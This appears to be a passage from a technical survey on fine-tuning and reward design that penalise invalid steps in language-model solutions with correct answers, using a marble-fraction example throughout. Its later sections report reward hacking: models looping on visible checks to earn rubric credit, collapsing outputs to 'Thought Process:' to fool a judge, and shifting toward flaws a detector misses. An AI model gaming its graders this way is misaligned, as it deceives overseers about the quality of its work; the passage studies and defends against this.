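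## Fine-tuning aimed at the faulty step

The remedies described so far change which solutions or problems a model learns from. A developer who has located a faulty step can instead change how training treats that step and leave the rest of the solution alone.

Suppose a jar holds 64 marbles, of which 16 are red, and a bag of 20 marbles has the same proportion of red ones. Asked how many marbles in the bag are not red, a model writes:

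1. In the jar, 16/64 of the marbles are red.
2. The bag has the same proportion, so 16/64 of its 20 marbles are red.
3. Cancelling the 6s gives 16/64 = 1/4.
4. A quarter of 20 is 5, so the bag has 5 red marbles.
5. That leaves 20 − 5 = 15 marbles that are not red.

A model can write a five-step solution that has the right answer and four valid steps, but whose step 3 reaches a true value by an invalid method. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on this solution makes all five steps more probable, including the invalid one. Discarding the solution would waste the four valid steps.

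### Masking the faulty step

A loss mask excludes chosen tokens from the training loss, which becomes

L = −Σ mₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the problem, yₜ is the solution's token at position t, and mₜ is 1 or 0. If every mₜ is 1, this is ordinary fine-tuning. To mask step 3, the developer sets mₜ to 0 for its tokens. The step stays in the text, so the probabilities of steps 4 and 5 still depend on it, but training no longer pushes the model to write it.

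Masking does not make the faulty step less probable, either. A model that already tends to cancel digits will probably keep doing so, because the training example does not show a valid way to get from step 2 to step 4. The model also still learns to write step 4 after a faulty step 3, so it learns to build on an invalid step without flagging it.

The effect is more useful when a trace contains a mistake and a later correction, because the model then learns the correction without learning to make the mistake. The main studies of masking use such traces.

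### Masks based on error messages and wrong answers

*SWE-Lego* (Tao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3 models to fix software bugs by imitating about 18,000 records of a larger model at work. In each record, the larger model issues commands and a terminal responds. The team searched the responses for error messages and masked the commands that caused them. They did not mask commands whose errors came from reproducing a bug or running tests, which are a normal part of the job.

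They measured the effect on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, with and without a curriculum that introduced easier tasks first.

| Model and training order | Issues fixed without masking | With masking |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, no curriculum | 39.4% | 41.8% |
| 8 billion parameters, easier tasks first | 40.2% | 42.2% |
| 32 billion parameters, no curriculum | 48.8% | 51.8% |
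| 32 billion parameters, easier tasks first | 50.4% | 52.6% |

Masking helped in all four comparisons, by 10 to 15 issues. Any one of these gains could be due to chance, but chance is less likely to explain all four.

About 14,000 of the records ended in a working fix, so many of the masked commands were mistakes on the way to a success, like the flawed step in a solution that reaches the right answer. But the terminal showed errors for these mistakes, and the larger model could respond to them. Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 produces no such error, because the result, 1/4, is correct.

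In *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models*, Han, Di and colleagues (2026) masked whole answers instead of single steps. They trained small models to write an answer, then a critique, and then a revision if the critique found an error. When the first answer was wrong, they masked it and trained only on the critique and revision. Removing the mask lowered a three-billion-parameter Qwen model's scores on every benchmark. The researchers suggest that, without the mask, the model had started to imitate the faulty reasoning.

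This mask would not apply to the marble solution, because its answer is right. In the training data, the critique of a right answer only confirms it, so the model would learn to write step 3 and then approve it. The reinforcement learning that follows has the same problem, because it rewards a critique for agreeing with the answer check. A critique that rejected the solution because of the cancelled 6s would not be rewarded.

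### Masking all the reasoning in right-answer traces

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to decide whether an assistant should speak up in a group conversation or stay silent. They collected traces in which the model had decided correctly and masked all the reasoning, so the model trained only on the final decision but still had the reasoning as context.

The model still wrote out its reasoning in about 99% of test cases, but its decisions did not improve. Mendi and Bent attribute this to the training examples, which came only from cases the model could already handle. The mask did protect the habit of reasoning. When they trained the model on examples that contained decisions but no reasoning, its macro-F1 score when it reasoned fell from 0.536 to 0.367. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to speaking and staying silent.

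This mask treated valid and invalid steps alike, so the result doesn't show what masking only the invalid ones would do. A direct test would start with solutions that reach the right answer and in which people have marked the invalid steps. One copy of a model would train on every step, another with the invalid steps masked, and a third with the same number of valid steps masked. Researchers would then count the invalid steps in each copy's solutions to new problems. None of these three studies made that comparison.

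### Training on a pair of steps

Step-level preference training can make a faulty step less likely and provide a replacement. Each example contains two next steps that follow the same prefix. For the marble problem, the prefix is the problem statement followed by steps 1 and 2. The preferred step is "Dividing top and bottom by 16 gives 16/64 = 1/4", and the rejected step is "Cancelling the 6s gives 16/64 = 1/4".

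Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Step-DPO*, adapted direct preference optimization to such pairs. For a preferred step s⁺ and a rejected step s⁻ at position k, the loss is

L = −log σ(β log ρ(s⁺) − β log ρ(s⁻))

ρ(s) = p(s | x, s₁, …, sₖ₋₁) / p_ref(s | x, s₁, …, sₖ₋₁)

where p is the model in training, p_ref is a frozen copy from before training, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The ratio ρ(s) is therefore how many times more probable training has made step s. The constant β controls how far the model moves from the frozen copy.

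Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If β is 0.4, doubling the probability of the valid step and halving that of the invalid one lowers the loss to 0.45. The loss uses steps 1 and 2 only as context and does not use steps 4 and 5.

The loss depends only on how the two ratios compare. Halving the valid step's probability and cutting the invalid one's to an eighth would also reduce the loss to 0.45. Training can therefore make both steps less likely, and a third step, possibly also invalid, may become more likely instead.

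Lai and colleagues built about 10,000 pairs of reasoning steps from solutions with wrong answers. People or GPT-4 found the first faulty step in each solution, and the model then wrote new continuations from just before it. When a continuation reached the right answer, its first step became the preferred step in a pair with the faulty one. Training on these pairs raised a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model from 61.7% to 64.7% on MATH, and a 7-billion-parameter one from 54.8% to 55.8%. In a comparison using 5,000 pairs, the larger model reached 64.1% when trained on pairs of steps and 62.5% when trained on pairs of whole solutions.

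Training on pairs of whole solutions can work better if the rejected ones are convincing. In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, Di, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write coherent solutions with wrong answers and used them as the rejected half of each pair. This improved a Qwen model that had already been through reinforcement learning by about 2% on average. So locating the error may not always be necessary when the answer is wrong.

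Neither method would reject the marble solution, because its answer is right. Step-DPO could even reinforce step 3. If another attempt went wrong at that point, a new continuation that cancelled the 6s would reach 15, and its first step could become the preferred one. Lai and colleagues recognised this risk and proposed checking the preferred steps by hand or with GPT-4. Without such a check, a step's label depends on the final answer. For example, the version of Step-DPO used for comparison in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) counts a step as correct if completions sampled from it reach the right answer, so cancelling the 6s would count as correct.

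### Misleading steps in right-answer solutions

In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) tested step-level training on solutions with right answers. They first checked whether bad steps in such solutions harm a model trained on them. They had a fine-tuned model write solutions and kept those with the right answer. They then inserted steps after which the model usually went wrong, but kept every final answer correct. A model trained on the altered solutions was less accurate than the model that wrote the originals, and it often produced more steps of the inserted kind.

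To find misleading steps, they used continuation scores, much as EntroCoT does. If Q(i) is the chance of reaching the right answer after step i, the step's advantage is

A(i) = Q(i) − Q(i − 1)

In one problem, Betty has half the money she needs for a $100 wallet. Her parents give her $15, her grandparents give her twice as much, and the question is how much more she needs. The solution correctly adds the gifts to get $45, then wrongly calculates that she needs 100 × 2 = $200 in total. It never uses the $200, and instead halves 100 to get 50 and subtracts 45 to get the right answer, 5. The method identified the doubling step as misleading because it had a low advantage.

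Setlur and colleagues tested whether preference training on low-scoring steps from wrong-answer solutions worked better when it also included low-scoring steps from right-answer solutions. Including them reduced the error rate on MATH at every training set size they tried. This is fairly direct evidence that acting on bad steps behind right answers can improve accuracy. But the additional pairs also gave the model more training data, and the comparison measured only its answers.

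Their pairs were also less precise than those in Step-DPO. The preferred item was a complete correct solution, and the rejected item was everything up to and including the bad step. Training therefore also lowered the probability of the valid steps before the bad one.

The method would miss the cancelled 6s because nearly every continuation succeeds once the correct value appears in the trace, as with a miracle step in EntroCoT. Setlur and colleagues warn of a similar case in which a model usually recovers from a bad step on the training problems, so the step looks good and training strengthens it.

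They also prove that, with ideal pairs, step-level preference training has the same solution as maximising

Σ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) · exp(A(i)/β)

where yᵢ is now a whole step. This resembles the masked loss, with a graded weight in place of 0 or 1. If β is 0.25, a step that lowers the chance of success by 0.5 has a weight of 0.14, and a step that leaves it unchanged has a weight of 1. The cancelled 6s would have a weight of about 1 or more, so this training would treat them as an ordinary good step.

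### Labelling every step

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Step-KTO*, used a judge model instead of continuations. Llama-3.1-70B labels every step as valid or invalid, and a program checks the final answer. No pairs are needed. With ρ(s) defined as before, each step has a value of

σ(β(log ρ(s) − z)) if the step is valid

σ(β(z − log ρ(s))) if it is invalid

where z measures how far the model has moved from its frozen copy. Training increases these values, along with a similar value for the whole solution that depends on its answer.

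If the judge catches the error in the marble solution, the step labels lower the probability of step 3 and raise that of the other four. But the answer is right, so the value for the whole solution raises the probability of all five steps. The two signals conflict at step 3, and whether it becomes more or less likely depends on their relative weights.

An easy problem like this one might never reach that stage. The model attempts each problem eight times, and the method drops the problem for that round if all eight answers are right. The method therefore doesn't correct flawed reasoning on problems the model reliably answers correctly, although Wen and colleagues found that such flaws persist.

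Unusually, Lin and colleagues measured the share of right-answer solutions that were flawed after training. They trained Llama-3.1-8B for three rounds, once with both kinds of label and once with answer labels only. They then used a different judge model, QwQ-32B-Preview, to look for errors in right-answer solutions to 500 MATH problems.

| Rounds of training | Flawed share, answer labels only | Flawed share, answer and step labels |
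|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.3% | 27.3% |
| 1 | 24.6% | 22.9% |
| 2 | 22.6% | 20.8% |
| 3 | 21.1% | 19.9% |

Most of the improvement happened without step labels. The final gap of 1.2 points is small enough to be due to chance.

Answer accuracy rose from 53.4% to 63.2% after training with step labels and to 60.6% after training without them. Multiplying each figure by the share of right answers with no detected error gives a verified accuracy of about 38.8% before training, 50.6% after training with step labels and 47.8% after training without them. The same calculation shows that the number of solutions with a right answer but a detected error fell only from about 73 to 63 with step labels and 64 without them. The share of right answers with a detected error therefore fell mainly because the model solved more problems with valid reasoning.

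### Preferring a correction

A newer method, from *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026), moves the comparison to the step after the error. The prefix includes the wrong step. The preferred continuation corrects it, and the rejected one is the next step the model would write if it did not correct the error. The loss has the same form as in Step-DPO.

For the marble problem, the prefix would be steps 1 to 3. The preferred continuation might point out that cancelling digits is not a valid way to simplify a fraction, then divide top and bottom by 16. The rejected one would be step 4. This trains the model against writing step 4 after the error, which masking step 3 would still teach it to do. However, this loss doesn't directly make the model less likely to write step 3.

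### Recovering from a planted error

Developers can also plant an error in a model's reasoning and reward the model for recovering from it. The idea comes from RECAP, a safety method that Peng and colleagues introduced in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025). RECAP starts the reasoning with a deliberately flawed passage and trains the model to recover. According to Amjith, Dusad and colleagues in *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025), RECAP makes models more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around their safety training.

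Amjith and colleagues adapted the method to competition mathematics. For each problem, GPT-4o-mini wrote an opening step with exactly one error that should lead to a wrong answer. Some were calculation errors, such as a changed sign, and others were reasoning errors, such as a misapplied rule. One opening step gives each angle of a regular n-sided polygon as 180n/(n − 2) degrees instead of 180(n − 2)/n, which produces an impossible 252 degrees for the seven-sided polygon in the problem.

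The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on 500 problems. A mixing fraction, α, sets the probability that a training example starts with a flawed step, so α = 0 is ordinary training and α = 1 gives every example an error to overcome. The reward was 1 for a right final answer and −1 for a wrong one. They had also tried a judge model that gave partial credit for earlier steps, but dropped it after it led to 31% accuracy in a trial, compared with 34% for the answer check.

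They tested each version on 100 problems, with and without a planted error.

| Training | Right answers, no planted error | Right answers, planted error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 20% |
| No planted errors | 41% | 19% |
| Calculation errors | 37% | 21% |
| Reasoning errors | 38% | 23% |
| Both kinds of error | 41% | 24% |

Training on both kinds of error gave the best result on problems with planted errors and did not lower accuracy on the others. Amjith and colleagues suggest that models learn more from reasoning errors than from calculation errors because they have to judge whether a step is logical, not just redo a sum. But the difference between the two was only two problems out of 100. Even the five-point gap between training on both kinds and training on none could be due to chance, as the researchers acknowledge. The best version still did much worse when it started from an error.

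### Fewer errors or cheaper ones

Learning to recover could make errors less frequent, or it could only reduce the damage they do. If a model makes an error in a share e of its attempts, its accuracy is

(1 − e)s + er

where s is its accuracy when it makes no error and r is its accuracy when it does. Training on planted errors acts directly on r. The prompt already contains the error, so the reward never depends on whether the model would have made it unaided. Any fall in e would be a side effect.

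The experiment can't show whether e fell, because Amjith and colleagues scored only final answers. The equal scores of 41% on ordinary problems don't rule out a benefit from better recovery either. Suppose the model makes an error in 60% of its attempts, and training raises its accuracy after an error by five points. Its overall accuracy would rise by only three points, less than the standard error of about five points on a test of 100 problems. A better test would count the errors in the model's unaided solutions before and after training, including errors the model later corrects.

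Correcting mistakes partway through a solution could still reduce the share of solutions judged flawed without making mistakes less frequent, because the annotators in the studies by Wang and colleagues and by Mang and colleagues did not fail a solution for a mistake that the model later corrected. Models have plenty of room to improve at this, since Han and colleagues found that more than 90% of revisions by large reasoning models left a right answer right or a wrong answer wrong.

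But an answer-only reward doesn't train a model to correct an error that leaves the answer intact. If a developer planted the cancelled 6s in the marble problem, the model would earn the full reward whether it continued with step 4 or stopped to object. To favour the objection, the developer could plant the error in a version of the problem where it changes the answer. With 24 marbles in the jar, 12 of them red, a model that cancels the 2s and carries on answers 15 instead of 10. Testing the trained model on the original jar would show whether it had learned to reject the invalid method or only to catch a wrong value.

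## Penalising flawed correct answers in reinforcement learning

An answer-only reward gives full reward to a model that simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by cancelling the 6s. Several teams have therefore changed the reward so that a right answer reached through an invalid step scores lower than one reached validly.

### Group-relative scoring

If a group's rewards have mean μ and standard deviation σ, GRPO gives rollout i an advantage of

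Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

The effect of a penalty therefore depends on what else is in the group.

Ding and colleagues built their method, FAPO (Flawed-Aware Policy Optimization), on this property. Their small detector reads every rollout that has the right answer, and the reward is

R = 1 if the answer is right and the detector finds no flaw

R = 0 if the answer is right and the detector finds a flaw

R = −1 if the answer is wrong

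The ordinary reward in their comparison is 1 for any right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The table gives the advantages in three groups of eight, assuming the detector makes no mistakes.

| Group | Reward | Valid solution | Flawed solution | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No valid, 2 flawed, 6 wrong | Ordinary | – | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| | FAPO | – | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 5 valid, 2 flawed, 1 wrong | Ordinary | +0.38 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
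| | FAPO | +0.71 | −0.71 | −2.12 |
| 6 valid, 2 flawed, none wrong | Ordinary | 0 | 0 | – |
| | FAPO | +0.58 | −1.73 | – |

FAPO changes nothing in the first group. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference between a one-point gap and a two-point gap, so a flawed solution gets +1.73 with or without FAPO. In the second group, the ordinary reward reinforces the flawed solutions, while FAPO discourages them.

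The sign follows from the mean. With v valid, f flawed and w wrong solutions in a group of n, the mean reward is (v − w)/n, and a flawed solution's advantage is

(0 − μ)/σ = −(v − w)/(nσ)

This turns negative as soon as valid solutions outnumber wrong ones, however many flawed ones there are. The change can therefore come at a different point in training for each problem. While a model can barely solve a problem, a flawed solution that reaches the correct answer still counts as progress. This fits the team's preliminary finding that flawed solutions help early in training and do harm later.

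The third group shows another advantage of FAPO, which keeps correcting flawed reasoning even on problems that the model always gets right. The model learns nothing from these problems under answer-only training, and Wen and colleagues found that flawed reasoning persisted on them.

But FAPO can only move a model towards valid solutions that the model already writes sometimes. Suppose a model has memorised an answer it can't derive, and its group contains seven flawed solutions, one wrong one and no valid one. Each flawed solution gets +0.38, the same as under the ordinary reward. Yuan, Mang and colleagues, who classified the six kinds of flaw, found 32 problems on which every right answer from their small model was flawed. On problems like these, FAPO's penalty would have no effect until the model wrote a valid solution.

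### How large the penalty should be

More generally, a flawed solution can receive a reward of 1 − λ, where λ is the size of the penalty. Its advantage then turns negative when v/w is greater than 2/λ − 1. Ding and colleagues chose λ = 1 so that this happens when valid solutions begin to outnumber wrong ones, then tried other values on a seven-billion-parameter model.

| Reward for a flawed solution | Penalty takes effect when v/w exceeds | Score |
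|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary reward) | Never | 32.1 |
| 1/3 | 2 | 34.6 |
| 0 (default) | 1 | 36.8 |
| −1/3 | 1/2 | 39.6 |

The harshest penalty in this comparison did best, so the default is probably too mild for this model. There is a limit to how harsh the penalty should be, though, because at −1 a flawed solution counts as a wrong answer, and the model learns nothing from a group without a valid solution.

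Ding and colleagues also argue that FAPO makes training more stable. They reason that the standard deviation grows once valid solutions outnumber wrong ones by more than three to one, which should shrink the advantages of right answers. In the second group in the first table, where the ratio is five to one, the standard deviation rises from 0.66 to 0.71, but the mean also falls, so a valid solution's advantage nearly doubles. The smoother learning curves they report must have another cause.

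### FAPO's results

The main comparison used Qwen2.5-32B, trained on mathematics problems with each reward. Qwen3-32B judged which correct answers were flawed, and people checked 20 solutions with correct answers for each model on each test.

| Result | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, ordinary reward | 38.9% | 29.5% | 51.0% |
| Right answers, FAPO | 42.4% | 33.5% | 53.1% |
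| Flawed share, ordinary reward | 15.5% | 10.9% | 45.7% |
| Flawed share, FAPO | 7.1% | 1.7% | 42.0% |
| Flawed in human check, ordinary reward | 4 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Flawed in human check, FAPO | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 7 of 20 |

Verified accuracy, estimated by combining the first four rows, rose from 32.9% to 39.4% on AIME 2024, from 26.3% to 32.9% on AIME 2025 and from 27.7% to 30.8% on GPQA-Diamond. In each case it rose by more than answer accuracy did. Answer accuracy also improved on two other mathematics tests and a programming test, and FAPO was ahead at nearly every checkpoint.

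The fall in the flawed share is less certain. Qwen3-32B also labelled the data that trained the detector, so a kind of flaw it misses could escape both the penalty and the evaluation. The independent human check also found fewer flawed solutions under FAPO, 9 out of 60 compared with 15 out of 60 under the ordinary reward, but chance could explain a difference of that size. On GPQA-Diamond, where a model can guess the right option, about two in five correct answers were still flawed.

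The detector's quality affected accuracy, which was lower when the team used the untrained Qwen3-4B-Instruct instead. That model catches almost every flaw but often flags sound work, so it would have penalised many valid solutions.

FAPO added less than 20% to the training time. The detector runs as a separate service and starts on each rollout as soon as the model finishes it. In the 32-billion-parameter run, the detector took 14% of the time, compared with 60% for generating the rollouts. Its critiques stay between 3,000 and 4,000 tokens even when the rollouts grow to 12,000, so the detector should take a smaller share of the time for models that reason at length.

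### Rewarding the proportion of correct steps

Ding and colleagues also tried a more detailed reward, which scored a solution by the proportion of its steps that came before the first detected error. Accuracy improved at first and then stalled. The model had learned to write only the steps it was very confident about.

The five-step marble solution shows why. Its error is in step 3, so it scores 2/5, or 0.4. If the model deletes step 3, the solution goes straight from "16/64 of its 20 marbles" to "a quarter of 20 is 5", and every remaining step is true. The score then rises to 1 unless the detector flags the gap, and Sun and colleagues found that detectors are bad at flagging gaps. Adding ten trivial steps to the beginning of the original solution would also raise its score, from 0.4 to 0.8.

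The missing step in this solution is easy to supply, but on a hard problem the step a model is least confident about is often the one the argument depends on. FAPO's single verdict gives the model less to exploit, because adding true steps to a flawed solution doesn't raise the reward. However, skipping a step still raises the reward from 0 to 1 if the detector misses the omission.

### A rubric for each problem

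Yuan, Mang and colleagues replaced the answer check with a score out of 10 for the whole solution. They had Gemini-2.5-Pro write a separate rubric for each training problem, and told it to use criteria that fit any valid method and describe something a marker can observe, and not to use vague terms such as "rigor". The example rubric in the instructions, for a proof that four points form a square, gives 1 point for stating a strategy, 6 for verifying the necessary properties and 3 for drawing the conclusion. A student who shows only that the four sides are equal can't get full marks, because the shape could be a rhombus.

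The team dropped problems that Gemini itself got wrong, then had it score a large number of solutions. When people checked 1,320 of those scores, they found 12 too high and 7 too low. A four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model then learned to reproduce the scores, first by supervised fine-tuning and then by reinforcement learning with the reward

1 − |s − s\*|/10

where s is its own score and s\* is Gemini's. The trained scorer separated good solutions from bad ones fairly well, though not cleanly. Among right-answer solutions, 98.2% of those it scored 0 were flawed, and so were 17.6% of those it scored 10.

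The main experiment trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base for 200 steps on about 9,000 problems. It used PPO, which is older than GRPO and estimates the expected reward with a second network instead of a group average. One copy received a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, while the other received its rubric score divided by 10.

On AIME 2024, Verified Pass@1024 rose from 26.7% with the answer reward to 62.6% with the rubric reward, with Gemini-2.5-Pro judging which solutions were valid. The gap between ordinary and verified Pass@1024 narrowed from 31.2 points to 21.3, so ordinary Pass@1024 rose from about 58% to 84%. The rubric-trained model therefore found correct answers to many more problems, as well as valid solutions to more of them.

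Gemini both wrote the rubrics and judged the results, so its judgements might have been biased towards solutions that resembled its own. Human labels offer some reassurance, as Gemini agreed with them on 88.1% of 859 right-answer solutions. It passed 8 of 152 flawed solutions from the answer-trained model but only 1 of 153 from the rubric-trained one, so its leniency would have favoured the answer-trained model. Even a low miss rate matters over 1,024 attempts, because a judge that passes 3% of flawed solutions, Gemini's overall rate, has a 78% chance of passing at least one of 50 such solutions.

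### Single attempts and the fall in miracle steps

Few users would make a thousand attempts at a problem. The rubric-trained model still led with fewer attempts, but by a smaller margin. Yuan, Mang and colleagues plot the single-attempt results but don't give exact figures.

Their human labels give a better idea of a typical attempt, because they cover the right answers among four attempts per question.

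| Training reward | Valid solutions | Flawed solutions | Flawed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 251 | 152 | 37.7% |
| Rubric score | 304 | 153 | 33.5% |

If both models answered the same questions, the rubric reward produced 53 more valid solutions and no fewer flawed ones. The drop in the flawed share is small enough that it could be due to chance.

This result is much less dramatic than the 71% fall in miracle steps, from 175 to 50, that the team also reports. That count excludes flawed solutions that Gemini gave a perfect rubric score, because the team wanted to study only errors that the reward could have influenced. But it would therefore miss the flawed solutions of a model that had learned to satisfy the rubric without reasoning soundly. The 71% is best read as the fall in miracle steps that rubric scoring can detect.

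Within the same count, neglected preconditions fell from 232 to 113 and unverified assumptions from 213 to 167. Errors that don't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, probably because the rubric-trained model writes longer solutions and checks its work more. On the problem that applies a three-part transformation to a point six times, the rubric-trained model proved that applying it twice returns any point to its original position, a fact missing from the answer-trained model's solution. The rubric-trained model then wrote a wrong coordinate while checking the answer. A strict count treats both solutions as flawed, although the rubric-trained model's is far better.

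### Rubric scores for single steps

A score for the whole solution still rewards its wrong steps along with its correct ones. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, measured how often this happens in 1,000 solutions from an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Half of the solutions with right answers contained at least one wrong step. In right-answer solutions, 18.2% of the steps were wrong and would be rewarded. In wrong-answer solutions, 49.9% of the steps were correct and would be penalised.

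They also found that a model can exploit a whole-solution rubric. After training with an earlier method of this kind, the model kept rewriting and rechecking steps in 48.1% of its attempts at AIME 2025 problems, often without finishing. The rubric gave credit for visible checking, so the model produced more of it.

Their own method assigns each rubric item to a step. GPT-5 solved about 16,000 problems several times, compared its right and wrong attempts, and listed what separated them. Some items reward ordinary good practice, some penalise known mistakes and some reward unusual insight. During training, a judge model decides which items a solution meets and at which step. The tokens in step k then get the advantage

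(R − μ)/σ + (dₖ − μₖ)/σₖ

The first term is the usual one, based almost entirely on the final answer. In the second, dₖ is the rubric credit for step k, and μₖ and σₖ are the mean and standard deviation of that credit across the group's rollouts.

Suppose five of eight attempts at the marble problem are right, and two of those five cancel the 6s in step 3. The first term gives each right-answer solution +0.77. If the rubric penalises digit cancelling and the step's credit is otherwise the same in every attempt, the second term gives step 3 of those two solutions −1.73. The total for that step is −0.96, so training makes the cancelling less likely while still reinforcing the valid steps around it. Step-level preference training has the same aim, but this method compares the model's own current attempts.

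The method compares steps by position, which is a weakness because step 3 of one solution may do quite different work from step 3 of another. The formula can then compare an easy step with a hard one.

On AIME 2025, the share of attempts with a correct answer and no wrong steps rose from 34.5% under the whole-solution rubric to 46.7%. Average accuracy over six mathematics tests rose by 3.57 points for the eight-billion-parameter model and 2.75 points for a 32-billion-parameter one. Xie and colleagues report that every correct answer their model gave on AIME 2025 was reached through correct steps only. Having no flawed solutions among the correct answers would be remarkable on such hard problems, and the result may partly reflect errors the judge can't detect.

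They also say that keeping the two terms separate removes the incentive to exploit the rubric. The separation does stop rubric scores from distorting the answer term, but the second term still raises the advantage of any step that earns rubric credit, whether or not the step helps, and 26.5% of attempts continued to loop.

### Learning to satisfy the judge

The looping is a mild case of the main objection to all these rewards. A model trained to satisfy a judge may learn to write what the judge accepts, which would lower the measured share of flawed answers without improving the reasoning.

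Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of imperfect reward checks and concluded that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. Random errors mostly slow learning down. If a detector catches 80% of flawed solutions and wrongly flags 10% of valid ones, FAPO gives valid solutions an average reward of 0.9 and flawed ones 0.2. Valid solutions still earn more, though the gap is 0.7 instead of the 1 that a perfect detector would give.

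Grading errors do much more harm when a model can learn to trigger them. In one experiment, the checker wrongly accepted any response containing the word "python", and the model's accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound checker. When the same kind of loophole worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it. In another case, a judge model gave credit for responses that merely opened like reasoning, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

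A collapse like that is unlikely under FAPO. A wrong answer earns −1 regardless of the detector's output, so fooling the detector can only raise a model's reward from 0 to 1 on a problem it has answered correctly. But when a rubric score for the whole solution replaces the answer check, a persuasive solution with a wrong answer can earn a high score. The rubric-trained model's accuracy nevertheless rose, at least over 200 training steps.

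FAPO's answer check can't prevent training from replacing flaws that the detector catches with flaws that it misses. Suppose that, of every 100 right answers, 20 contain a kind of flaw that the detector catches 95% of the time and 10 contain a kind that it catches 20% of the time. The detector flags 21 solutions. The first kind receives an average reward of 0.05 and the second 0.8, so training favours the second. If the model ends up with 30 solutions containing the second kind and none containing the first, the measured share of flawed solutions falls from 21% to 6%, while the true share stays at 30%.

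Nobody has shown that this happened in FAPO or in the rubric studies, but the conditions for it exist. Judge models catch circular reasoning far more reliably than missing steps, and a model can easily leave a step out. Evaluating with a different judge may not help much. According to Gupta and Joshi, leading judge models share so many mistakes that nine of them provide about as much information as two independent judges.

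One defence is to retrain the judge on the tricks a model discovers. In one cited study, this cut the number of wrongly accepted responses during training from an average of 655 to 42. A new search still found tricks that fooled the retrained judges between 9% and 31% of the time.

### What the training record cannot reveal

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that a developer can't, in general, detect such a shift by watching the training run closely. They consider a fixed check that accepts every correct response and also some incorrect ones, which they call accepted errors. If "correct" means a right answer with valid steps, a solution with a right answer but flawed steps is an accepted error of the answer check. Under FAPO, such a solution is an accepted error of the combined check if the detector misses it.

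The proof compares two possible worlds. In both, a model reaches 15 in the marble problem sometimes by dividing top and bottom by 16 and sometimes by cancelling the 6s, and the check accepts either method. Both methods are valid in the first world, but only dividing is valid in the second. The check behaves identically in the two worlds, so the prompts, responses, rewards and gradients have the same distribution. Any alarm based only on these data must go off equally often in both worlds, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

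Knowing that some accepted responses are wrong doesn't help to find them. For any accepted response, the record is consistent with a world in which a monitor mislabels it at least half the time. No adjustment based on the record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also reducing correct solutions. The record is equally consistent with a world in which cancelling is valid and dividing is not, where the same adjustment would do harm.

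In practice, developers know that cancelling digits is invalid, and that knowledge comes from outside the training record. The theorem shows that some outside knowledge of this kind is necessary, but not how much.

Moya and colleagues also work out when accepted errors become a larger share of accepted responses. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the average directions in which the weights must move to make correct responses, accepted errors and rejected responses more probable, and let q be the current share of errors among accepted responses. In an idealised model of training, that share grows if

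(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The first term is positive if the change that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours errors over correct responses. It can also be negative, in which case learning the task properly reduces errors. The second term is never negative and grows with q, so errors that are already common tend to become more common. In a simple simulation, correctness rose throughout when 10% of accepted responses were errors at the start, rose and then fell at 30%, and fell throughout at 50%. These thresholds are specific to the simulation, but they suggest that the share of a model's accepted responses that are flawed before reinforcement learning deserves attention.

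### Auditing a sample of solutions

Their remedy is to find out whether some of the accepted responses are really correct. Each such audit supplies information that the check can't. If g is the ordinary reward gradient and p_A is the probability of the errors found by audit, training follows

g − λP∇p_A

where λ sets the strength of the correction. The matrix P removes any part of the correction that lies along g, so that acceptance keeps rising as fast as before. Since every accepted response is either correct or an error, whatever probability the correction takes from accepted errors goes to correct responses.

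They tested this on a half-billion-parameter Qwen2 model that had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The check covered only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint in which only those two digits were correct, so the model could pass the check by copying the hint.

| Training | Responses accepted | Responses correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 99.4% | 2.2% |
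| Every accepted response audited | – | 97.2% |
| A quarter of accepted responses audited | – | 95.2% |

With ordinary training, the model scored almost perfectly on the training reward but nearly lost the skill. Auditing a quarter of the accepted responses was enough to reverse this.

Flawed reasoning would be harder to correct than hint-copying. Copying the hint is one behaviour, so catching it once provides evidence about every other case, whereas invalid steps in mathematics come in at least six kinds. The theoretical guarantee assumes that audits cover all the errors the model makes. The audits in the experiment were also exact, while Uesato and colleagues' annotators often disagreed about whether a solution contained a mistake.

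The amount of human reading required is another obstacle. The rubric study's training run involved at least 100,000 rollouts. If half of them had right answers, auditing a quarter of those would mean reading about 13,000 solutions. Using audits only to measure the problem would take much less reading. If people read 200 randomly chosen right-answer solutions at intervals during training, they could usually estimate a flawed share of 30% to within about six percentage points, and they would notice a large shift towards flaws that the detector misses.

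### Penalising faults that a program can recognise

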